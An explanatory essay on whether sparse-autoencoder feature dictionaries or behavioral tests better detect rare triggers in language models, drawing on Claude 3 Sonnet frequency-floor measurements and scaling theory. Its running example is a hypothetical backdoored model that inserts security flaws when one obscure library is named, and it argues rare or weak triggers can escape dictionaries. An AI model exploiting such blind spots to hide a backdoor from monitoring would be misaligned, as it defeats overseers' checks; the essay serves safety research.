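# Rare triggers: how often a feature dictionary must see one, compared with a behavioral test

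## The two methods and the argument about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers cannot test a model on every input it will receive, so it may behave well on the inputs they tried and badly on others. Researchers look for such failures in two ways. They can run the model on many inputs and grade its answers, which is a behavioral test. Or they can examine the model's internal workings and list the concepts it represents, hoping that the list includes whatever triggers the bad behavior. They usually make this list, called a dictionary, with a sparse autoencoder.

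Rare concepts tend to be missing from feature dictionaries, while a behavioral test could in principle catch a rare trigger the first time it appears. The conclusion that a dictionary covers less than a test depends on several separate claims, which are easier to tell apart once the parts of each method are clear.

### Features and superposition

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Much research on the inner workings of models assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the activations shift along a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. A feature is a concept that the model itself represents, so on this assumption each feature corresponds to a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)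 give arguments and evidence for the assumption in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it is still an assumption. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built a large project on it and noted in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the theory had not been tested much.

Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This would prevent anyone from listing a model's features by going through its dimensions one at a time, as they could if each feature had its own dimension.

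The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Their strengths are $f_1 \geq 0$ and $f_2 \geq 0$, and the network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ identifies it and the absolute value of $h$ is its strength. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second therefore makes errors only when both are present and partly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that such a decoder recovers nearly all the variance of the two features as they become rarer. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than half of the variance.

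Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the neighboring features. Rare features interfere less often because they seldom occur together.

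This matters for rare triggers because it means a model gains little by leaving rare concepts out. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models had information about several of them, even though their names presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition in a network that has already been trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early papers to apply the method to language models, describes the goal as a dictionary in which every unknown feature of the network has an entry that points in nearly the same direction.

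The autoencoder is a small network with two layers, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of $F$ numbers. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the $i$-th number is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right),$$

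where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of $F$ learned directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}.$$

Each index $i$ is one latent, that is, one entry of the dictionary. Its decoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$ gives the direction, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ gives how strongly the latent activates on a particular token. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

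$$\text{loss} = \text{average over the training text of } \big( R + \lambda S \big),$$

where

$$R = |\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} |\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}|\, f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

Vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term, $R$, is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, $S$, is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every latent in use, at a price that the researcher sets through $\lambda$. (The length of the decoder vector appears in the penalty to close a loophole. Without it, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every decoder vector to match, and so escape the charge.)

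The two terms conflict. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every latent on every token, and no single latent would mean much. The penalty favors rebuilding each vector from a few latents that fit it well. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI get sparsity without the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest latents on each token and setting the rest to zero.

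The literature uses "feature" inconsistently. Templeton and colleagues use it for dictionary entries. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), in its glossary, reserves it for a true but unknown property of the data and calls a dictionary component a latent. The glossary's usage suits a question about coverage better, because a model may well have a feature for which the dictionary has no latent.

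Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. About 2% of the latents in the smallest Claude dictionary were dead, against roughly 65% in the largest. The share of dead latents depends largely on training technique. Gao and colleagues changed the encoder's initialization, added a loss term that makes dead latents activate again, and trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore be a poor measure of how many concepts it holds.

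A trained dictionary is at first only a collection of directions. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person, or more often another language model, what they have in common. Nobody needs to name the concept beforehand, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the method's main strength. They argue that simpler tools are better at detecting a concept that a researcher can already specify, but that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts the researcher did not have in mind. Elhage and colleagues described a larger hope for safety work, suggesting that a list of all of a model's features might make it possible to say that certain kinds of behavior are not in the model at all. A list that missed rare concepts would undermine that hope.

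### Triggers and behavioral tests

A trigger is something in the input that makes the model show a particular behavior. As a running example, suppose a model writes sound code unless the request mentions one obscure software library, in which case the code contains a security flaw. The mention of the library is the trigger, and the flawed code is the behavior. Suppose the library comes up once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, or about once in a thousand novels, so the trigger rate is $10^{-8}$ per token.

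A rate this low makes the usual count of dead latents unreliable. A sample of 10 million tokens contains, on average, a tenth of a mention of the library. A latent that activated on every mention of the library and on nothing else would usually not activate on the sample, so the rule would count it as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, describes dead latents as wasted capacity. That is reasonable for its data, where the rarest feature has a base firing probability of 1 in 2,000. On natural text, some latents counted as dead could be good latents for very rare things.

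Anthropic describes an evaluation as giving an AI an input and then applying grading logic to its output. A behavioral test does this without using the model's activations. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work into three parts. A dataset supplies the inputs, a "solver" produces the model's answers, and a "scorer" grades them by comparing text or by asking another model. Testers can write the inputs to check a particular suspicion, or they can sample what people ordinarily write. Ordinary text makes the comparison with a feature dictionary simplest, because the trigger rate is then the same for both methods.

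Whether such a test catches a trigger depends on the trigger rate, the expression rate and the recognition rate. The expression rate is the probability that the model shows the behavior when the trigger is present. The recognition rate is the probability that the grader notices the behavior when the model shows it. If half of the answers about the library contain the flaw and the grader notices it four times in five, the test catches 40% of the mentions it comes across.

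The two methods also find different things first. A test finds the behavior when a grader sees flawed code, but the cause still has to be found somewhere in the prompt. The testers did not have to guess the trigger, although they did have to tell the grader what kind of behavior to look for. With a dictionary, a researcher starts from the concept, learning that a latent activates on mentions of the library, and still has to discover that those mentions change the code. One way is to turn the latent up or down by hand and watch the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with many of their latents.

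A method's coverage is the set of triggers it would reveal within a given budget of text or compute. The definition must include the budget because either method will reveal more triggers with more text.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that the dictionary covers less than the test needs two more terms. The chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept rises gradually with the concept's frequency in the training text, with no sharp cutoff. The frequency floor is the frequency at which that chance reaches 50%. The occurrence count of a concept is the number of times it appears in the dictionary's training text, which is its frequency multiplied by the number of tokens.

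1. A dictionary gives a concept its own latent only if the concept's frequency in the training text is above some floor.
2. A concept at that floor has already occurred many times in the training text.
3. A behavioral test reveals a trigger if the trigger occurs once among the test's inputs.
4. A dictionary reveals a trigger only if the trigger has its own latent.

Therefore, on the same text, the dictionary covers less than the test.

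If the dictionary reveals a trigger, that trigger has its own latent (premise 4), so its frequency is above the floor (premise 1). It has therefore occurred many times (premise 2), and a test on the same text would have revealed it too (premise 3). So the test reveals every trigger that the dictionary reveals. It also reveals any trigger that occurs at least once but stays below the floor, which the dictionary misses. This is a strong tendency with exceptions on both sides, because the floor marks an even chance rather than a sharp cutoff. The argument also assumes that some triggers fall in the range that only the test covers, and that both methods process the same amount of the same text.

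Premise 1 is empirical, because whether a dictionary has a floor, and where, depends on how training goes and not on the definition of a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues measured a floor on Claude 3 Sonnet. There are signs of one outside language too. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder trained on photographs of birds had no latent for purple underparts, which the paper attributes to how few of the birds have them. A different training procedure might move the floor. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a procedure meant to cancel the disadvantage of rare features.

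Premise 2 is also empirical. Multiplying the floor by the number of training tokens gives the occurrence count at the floor, but only experiments can establish the floor and whether that count is large.

Premise 3 combines a conceptual claim with an empirical one. The conceptual claim is that one answer recognized as flawed is enough to prove that the model can produce flawed answers. The empirical claim is the assumption that the model shows the behavior on that one occasion and that the grader notices, which means setting both the expression rate and the recognition rate to 1.

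Premise 4 is largely conceptual, because it depends on what counts as finding a trigger. If finding it means identifying one latent in the dictionary that stands for this trigger and nothing else, the premise is close to true by definition, and the dictionary must be very large. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) observes, a dictionary that gives each concept its own latent needs at least as many latents as there are concepts. But a looser definition might also count a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The obscure library might likewise show up as an unusual combination of common latents. How often a researcher would notice such a combination is an empirical question.

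The library illustrates the gap that the argument claims between the two methods. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. The library would come up about 400 times in that much text if it appeared once in every 100 million tokens. If the floor is higher than that frequency, those 400 mentions would probably not produce a latent. A test run on the same text would, on average, reach the first mention within the first 100 million tokens, or 1/400 of the total.

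## The frequency floor measured on Claude 3 Sonnet

The claim that a concept needs some minimum frequency to get its own latent rests mainly on one experiment, which Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024 along with their dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They wanted to know how fully the dictionaries covered the model's concepts and what determined whether a given concept was included.

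### How the experiment worked

All three dictionaries describe activations from the middle of the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. A concept that Claude represents only in its early or late layers would therefore be missing from all three, however common it was.

Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, so that they could estimate how often a concept appears by counting the word. They included both common and very rare words.

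To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to explain what each one responded to. A human rater then decided whether any of the explanations specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. The standard was fairly strict. For Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

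They measured frequency with a string search of text similar to the dictionaries' training text, counting how often each name appeared with a space on either side.

The two measurements were closely related. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those it mentioned rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was roughly the same in all four categories, so the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one category, such as the names of elements.

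### Where the floor lies

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues plotted the share of concepts that had a latent against the frequency of the concepts. In all three dictionaries the floor, where this share reaches 50%, was slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. The floors follow from the shares of dead latents by simple arithmetic:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
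|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The actual floors are slightly lower than the frequencies in the last column. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive latents, and its floor is about 11 times lower.

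The three curves also have nearly the same shape. Let $p$ be a concept's frequency per token and $N$ the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues plotted the results against $pN$ instead of $p$, the curves approximately overlapped. In other words,

$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) \approx S(\log pN),$$

where $S$ is a single S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes 50% when $pN$ is slightly below 1. Take a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens. Its $pN$ is about 0.1 in the smallest dictionary, 0.27 in the middle one and 1.2 in the largest, so it has a better than even chance of a latent only in the largest. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the relationship comes from Zipf's law, the tendency of the $n$-th most common item in a collection to be about $1/n$ as common as the first.

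Extrapolating from this relationship, "Scaling Monosemanticity" expects that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one specific to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The training text would have to grow in the same proportion if learning each concept takes a fixed number of occurrences. This extrapolation goes far beyond the three dictionaries measured, which span a factor of 11 in alive latents, since a billion is 85 times as many as the largest has. The share of dead latents also rose steeply with dictionary size. If it stayed at 65%, a dictionary with a billion alive latents would have nearly 3 billion in total.

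The obscure software library in the running example comes up once in 100 million tokens. To have an even chance of containing a latent for it, a dictionary would need slightly fewer than 100 million alive latents, about eight times as many as the largest Claude dictionary has. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has about 15 million alive latents. If the same relationship held for GPT-4, which nobody appears to have tested, the floor would be near 1 in 15 million tokens, and that dictionary would probably lack a latent for the library too.

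### How precise these numbers are

The number of alive latents is itself uncertain for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive through a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that activates once in 12 million tokens would activate 0.83 times in such a sample on average. If its activations are scattered at random, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

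$$e^{-10/12} \approx 0.43.$$

So a good latent for a concept near the floor has about a 43% chance of being counted as dead. In real text the chance may well be higher, because a document that mentions a rare thing once tends to mention it again. If the activations came in bursts of five, there would be one burst in 60 million tokens, and the chance would be about 85%. But many latents also respond weakly to related things, which makes them less likely to stay inactive across the whole sample.

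This problem barely affects the smaller dictionaries. If activations were scattered randomly, the sample would miss a latent that activates once in 2.7 million tokens about 2.5% of the time, and one that activates once in a million tokens about 0.005% of the time. The miscount doesn't change the measured floor, which comes from the concept search and the string counts, but it can distort the relationship between the floor and $N$. For example, if 16 million latents in the largest dictionary were really alive, its floor would be slightly above $1/N$ instead of slightly below. Extrapolating to a billion latents is uncertain for the same reason.

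The string search both overcounts and undercounts mentions. Templeton and colleagues note that it overcounts a word like "lead", which usually doesn't refer to the metal. It also misses plurals, mentions followed by a comma or full stop, and mentions in other languages, even though many latents respond to the same concept in several languages. If the search missed half of all mentions, a concept at the floor of the largest dictionary would actually occur about once in 6 million tokens, so the true floor would be higher than the reported one and the dictionary would cover less.

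The search for latents also misses some, such as one that ranks sixth on the last token or one that Claude explains badly, so the dictionary seems to cover fewer concepts than it does. The rater accepts latents that represent only part of a concept, which has the opposite effect. None of these errors is likely to change the floor by a factor of a hundred, but they are a good reason not to take the difference between "1 in 12 million" and "1 in 8 million" seriously.

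Luck in training may partly explain why some concepts below the floor have latents and some above it do not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of what they learned across seeds. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like those used on Claude, were more consistent than those that keep only the $k$ largest latents. Rare concepts seem to be learned less dependably. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) compares repeated training runs of much smaller autoencoders and finds that frequently active latents reappeared more reliably. The relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000.

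Templeton and colleagues trained only one dictionary of each size, so their curves can't show whether a dictionary missed a concept by chance or because of a lasting difference between concepts. If chance matters a lot near the floor, a second dictionary of the same size would pick up some of the concepts the first one missed. A researcher who trained several could find concepts somewhat below the floor of any single one, but would need several times the compute.

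### The dictionary's data and the model's data

Templeton and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If a latent is missing, the dictionary may have been trained on too few examples of the concept, or Claude may have been trained on too few to form a distinct feature for the dictionary to find.

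The argument about coverage depends on the first explanation. If the model has no feature for a rare concept, a dictionary without a latent for that concept isn't missing anything.

When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, and in many areas it could name tens of individual streets. Yet Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving about 13 without one. They conclude that the model contains many more features than they had found.

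This is good evidence that the dictionary doesn't cover everything the model has learned, but weaker evidence that it is missing features that exist in the middle layer. A model that can output a borough's name must store the information somewhere, but it might do so in other layers, or as a combination of more general features, without giving the borough its own direction in the middle layer.

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only the dictionary's training text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did something close to this on Claude 3 Sonnet, and described it in the September 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. They looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few in a dictionary of 34 million latents. The most relevant latents concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs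 and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts was specifically about modifying pathogens.

Claude was the same throughout, so what it had or had not learned cannot explain the change. For this topic, at least, the obstacle seems to have been the scarcity of examples in the dictionary's own training data. The result is still modest. The notes do not give the topic's frequency before and after, so readers cannot tell from them how far the floor would have to move or whether it lies where Templeton and colleagues put it. Synthetic text may also have its own regularities, which a dictionary would learn along with the subject. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

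On balance, the evidence favors the first explanation for at least part of the original curve, but how much it explains is unknown. Someone could find out by training several dictionaries on the same model, varying how often the same concepts appear in their training text, and plotting the curve again.

### Features that may be too rare to find

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the Claude dictionaries, extends the example of the boroughs in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, where he asks what share of a model's features a dictionary finds. By his count, the largest dictionary had found about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Olah supposes that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of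 them has a feature, there must be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, and each must be correspondingly rarer in the text.

Olah adds two more examples. Claude can identify him, but the dictionaries were nowhere near having a latent for him. Models may also have features that only reproduce one memorized passage, and these could be extremely numerous and almost never active. Olah compares such features to dark matter, in the older sense of matter that astronomers could not observe directly but could detect by its influence. Rare features might be the vast majority, and resolving those below some frequency may be "effectively impossible" without a significant breakthrough.

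A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, about the dictionary size the floor implies for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Olah also assumes that rarer features need larger dictionaries. But he starts from what the model can answer rather than from a curve fitted to elements and animals.

The argument is weakest in its step from knowledge to features. Claude can answer a question about a coffee shop without having a feature dedicated to that shop, just as it might know a borough through a combination of features. If models store most of their rare knowledge in combinations, there may be far fewer undiscovered features than Olah's count suggests. He presents the argument as a possibility.

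He also writes that whether the limit is permanent depends on finding variants of dictionary learning that are orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considers possible but very uncertain.

Olah remarks that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for understanding what a model does most of the time, but it is much less clear for triggers, because their harm need not be proportional to their frequency. A library that appears once in 100 million tokens barely affects an average over all text, but every program that uses it may contain a security flaw.

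### From named concepts to triggers

Templeton and colleagues measured the frequency floor for concepts with short, unambiguous names, not for triggers. This probably makes the results look better than they would for triggers in general.

The name of a chemical element appears at a definite place in the text, so a researcher can type it into a prompt and look at the latents on the last token. The same is true of a mention of an obscure library, but not of many other possible triggers. A model might misbehave only when a request combines two ordinary conditions or is written in a certain style, and a string search can't count either kind of trigger. For a style that runs through a whole document, it isn't even clear what "once per 12 million tokens" would mean. The floor for such triggers could be higher or lower than for names, and the experiment gives no direct information about which.

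The experiment also started from a list of known concepts, so it measures whether the dictionary has a latent for a concept that someone already knows to look for. An investigator who does not know the trigger has to notice the right latent among 12 million others and then discover that it affects the model's behavior. The published curves don't measure how often that would happen, so they give an upper limit on what a dictionary would reveal in practice, assuming that finding a trigger means finding a latent for it.

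Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, that latent may not respond every time the concept appears. In the July notes, Anthropic's Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried to measure how often it does. They had Claude pick out the relevant passages from 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, then checked whether the matching latent was active. The latents did not fit their labels perfectly, and several latents together sometimes seemed to cover a broad topic. They could not measure this for the Golden Gate Bridge, because the snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too few relevant passages. An obscure library is mentioned much less often than a famous landmark, so a similar check on its latent would need far more text, or text chosen because it mentions the library.

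Finally, a latent for a bad behavior does not identify what triggers it. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, but they warn against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without tending to lie. Similarly, a latent that activates on flawed code might well be active when Claude writes the flawed program, but it would not show that the library was the cause.

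### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have published the same curve for another language model. Some researchers start from this result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), for example, argues for specialized dictionaries because general ones can learn what is frequent in the pretraining data and miss the rare concepts of a particular field. The paper uses this point to motivate its method and does not measure the floor itself.

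The closest thing to a replication is a theoretical result from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Under some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features will approximately recover the most prevalent ones in its training data. A larger dictionary keeps those and adds less prevalent ones. This is what we would expect if there is a frequency floor that falls as the dictionary grows.

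They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features found by dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, which suggests that larger dictionaries keep most of what smaller ones find. They also trained dictionaries on five different collections of text and found that pairs of them shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Because the model was the same, this is consistent with the idea that a dictionary's training data affects which features it finds. But Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries can differ even when only the random seed changes, so the data may not account for all of the difference.

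These tests support the view that common features appear first and rare ones later. They do not show where the frequency floor is, because they compare dictionaries with one another rather than with the frequency of known concepts. The largest of these dictionaries is also about 90 times smaller than the alive part of the largest Claude dictionary.

Enlarging a dictionary can also change how it represents a concept. Templeton and colleagues saw a single latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that some broad concepts became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at still larger sizes. A concept can therefore be well above the floor and still lack its own latent in a particular dictionary.

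Autoencoders can do very well on rarer features in artificial data, where researchers know the true features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses a benchmark with 16,384 known features. In one run, the least frequent quarter of them had an F1 score of about 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a latent catches with the share of the latent's activations that are correct. But the benchmark's rarest feature, at 1 in 2,000, is about 6,000 times as common as a concept at the floor of the largest Claude dictionary. The result is therefore compatible with a floor at one in several million but does not test it.

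The remaining evidence, on the rare bird, comes from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, which looked for latents that matched human labels on photographs of birds. For a cone-shaped bill, the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents all showed one. For purple underparts, which had no latent, none of the top four photographs showed the attribute.

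The researchers attribute this single example to rarity, but it could have other causes. The dictionary had 256 latents and the dataset has 312 labeled attributes, so the dictionary could not have given each attribute its own latent even if all of them had been common. It also did poorly on orange upperparts because the matched latents responded to orange anywhere on the bird, which looks like a problem of detail more than of frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes several separate obstacles to recovering a feature, including the coverage of the training data, the geometry of the model's representation, and errors by the encoder.

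In the bird study, the image model, CLIP, held information about the birds' attributes that the dictionaries had not isolated. Simple classifiers trained to read each attribute directly from CLIP's activations did much better on average than the latents. For two of the four types of autoencoder, the match between latents and bird attributes was best at 256 or 512 latents and got worse in larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries were overfitting a small set of photographs.

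## Why a dictionary skips rare concepts

On Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency floor fell roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents. This is expected if the model has more features than the dictionary has latents and training leaves out the rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this should happen. They adapt Ari Brill's theory of how neural networks divide their capacity among different parts of their data.

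### Dividing latents among features

Suppose feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and the dictionary uses $n_i$ of its $N$ latents for that feature. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular directions. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the features present. If $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, the average loss is

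$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The model assumes that training finds the division of latents that makes this sum smallest.

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present with a strength of 1. When a feature is present but has no latent, the loss is 1. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$, and further latents for the same feature don't help. Since feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. A dictionary with $N$ latents therefore has the lowest loss when each of the $N$ most frequent features gets one.

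For example, take a dictionary with three latents, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, and five features, one of which is a rare trigger, T:

| Feature | Tokens with the feature, per million | Loss saved by a latent, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 |
| B | 200 | 180 |
| C | 100 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 45 |
| T | 10 | 9 |

With no latents, the loss over a million tokens is 760. Latents for A, B and C reduce it to 130. Moving the third latent from C to T would raise it to 211, so T gets a latent only when the dictionary has five latents. T is no harder to represent than A, since a single latent would reconstruct it perfectly, but it contributes very little to the average loss.

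To predict how the loss changes with dictionary size $N$, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so frequencies fall faster when $\alpha$ is larger. The features without a latent then add a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which matches the power laws researchers see when they train larger dictionaries. In the model, as in the Claude experiment, larger dictionaries add common concepts before rare ones.

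The model predicts a sharp cutoff, but in the experiment the measured chance of having a latent rises gradually with frequency. Differences in feature strength could explain part of this.

### Strength as well as frequency

Real features probably differ in how far they shift the activations. Michaud and colleagues do not work out how this affects the ranking of discrete features, but the derivation is short.

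Let feature $i$ have strength $s_i$. Without a latent, the squared error is $s_i^2$. With a latent that contributes an amount $f$ in the right direction, the loss is $(s_i - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is smallest when $f = s_i - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda s_i - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\left(s_i^2 - \lambda s_i + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p_i\left(s_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

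provided that $s_i$ is more than $\lambda/2$. If the penalty is small compared with the strength, this is close to $p_i s_i^2$. The best dictionary therefore ranks features by their frequency times their squared strength.

Suppose T in the example is four times as strong as the other features. Its score is $10 \times 4^2 = 160$, compared with 100 for C, so T gets the third latent and C gets none. A rare but strong trigger can enter the dictionary before a weaker concept that is ten times as common.

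By this formula, a concept that is $r$ times rarer than the floor must be $\sqrt{r}$ times as strong as a typical concept at the floor. The obscure software library is about eight times rarer than the floor of the largest Claude dictionary, so it would need to shift the activations about 2.9 times as far as usual. For the smallest dictionary, it would need to shift them 10 times as far.

It is unclear whether triggers tend to be this strong. A trigger must affect later layers to change the model's behavior, but a small shift in the activations can have a large effect if those layers are sensitive to its direction. Leaving a backdoor out of the dictionary could therefore add very little reconstruction error, even if the backdoor greatly changes the output.

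How long a feature stays active also matters, because the loss is computed over tokens, not mentions. If a feature for the library stays active through the 300 tokens of code that follow a mention, it is present on about one token in 330,000. But the measured floors are based on counts of names, and features for ordinary concepts may also stay active after the name, so the library would have an advantage only if its feature stayed active longer than theirs.

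Differences in strength would make the measured curve gradual even if the underlying cutoff were sharp. If one concept is three times as strong as another, it can appear one-ninth as often and still get a latent. The formula also implies that under this kind of penalty, even a common feature would never get a latent if it were weaker than $\lambda/2$, because representing it doesn't reduce the loss.

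### When common features take many latents

So far each feature has needed only one latent, but some features may have several dimensions. For example, a model might represent the day of the year as a point on a circle, with the end of December next to the beginning of January. Michaud and colleagues call such features manifolds and worry that a dictionary could use a great many latents to represent them.

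Researchers trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, leveling off only after dozens had fitted on the circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, a pattern the researchers call tiling.

Tiling can keep a rare feature out of the dictionary. Suppose the circle is present on one token in 100, and one more latent reduces the loss on each of those tokens by only 0.0001. The average reduction is one millionth per token. Ignoring the penalty, this equals the reduction from the first latent for a feature of strength 1 that appears once in a million tokens. If a feature of that strength is any rarer, adding another latent to the circle reduces the loss more than giving the feature its first latent.

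To see how far this could go, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly and keeps rewarding more latents. In the best division, one more latent saves the same amount on every feature that has any, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, as in the simple case. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of all the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features it finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features.

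A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature was simply on or off. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the remaining 97 million or so latents all went to the manifold.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. The dictionary stops adding latents to the manifold when another one there saves no more than a latent for a new feature. If the manifold has $n$ latents and the dictionary has found $D$ features, this happens at

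$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ equal to 97 million, $D$ is about 2.9 million.

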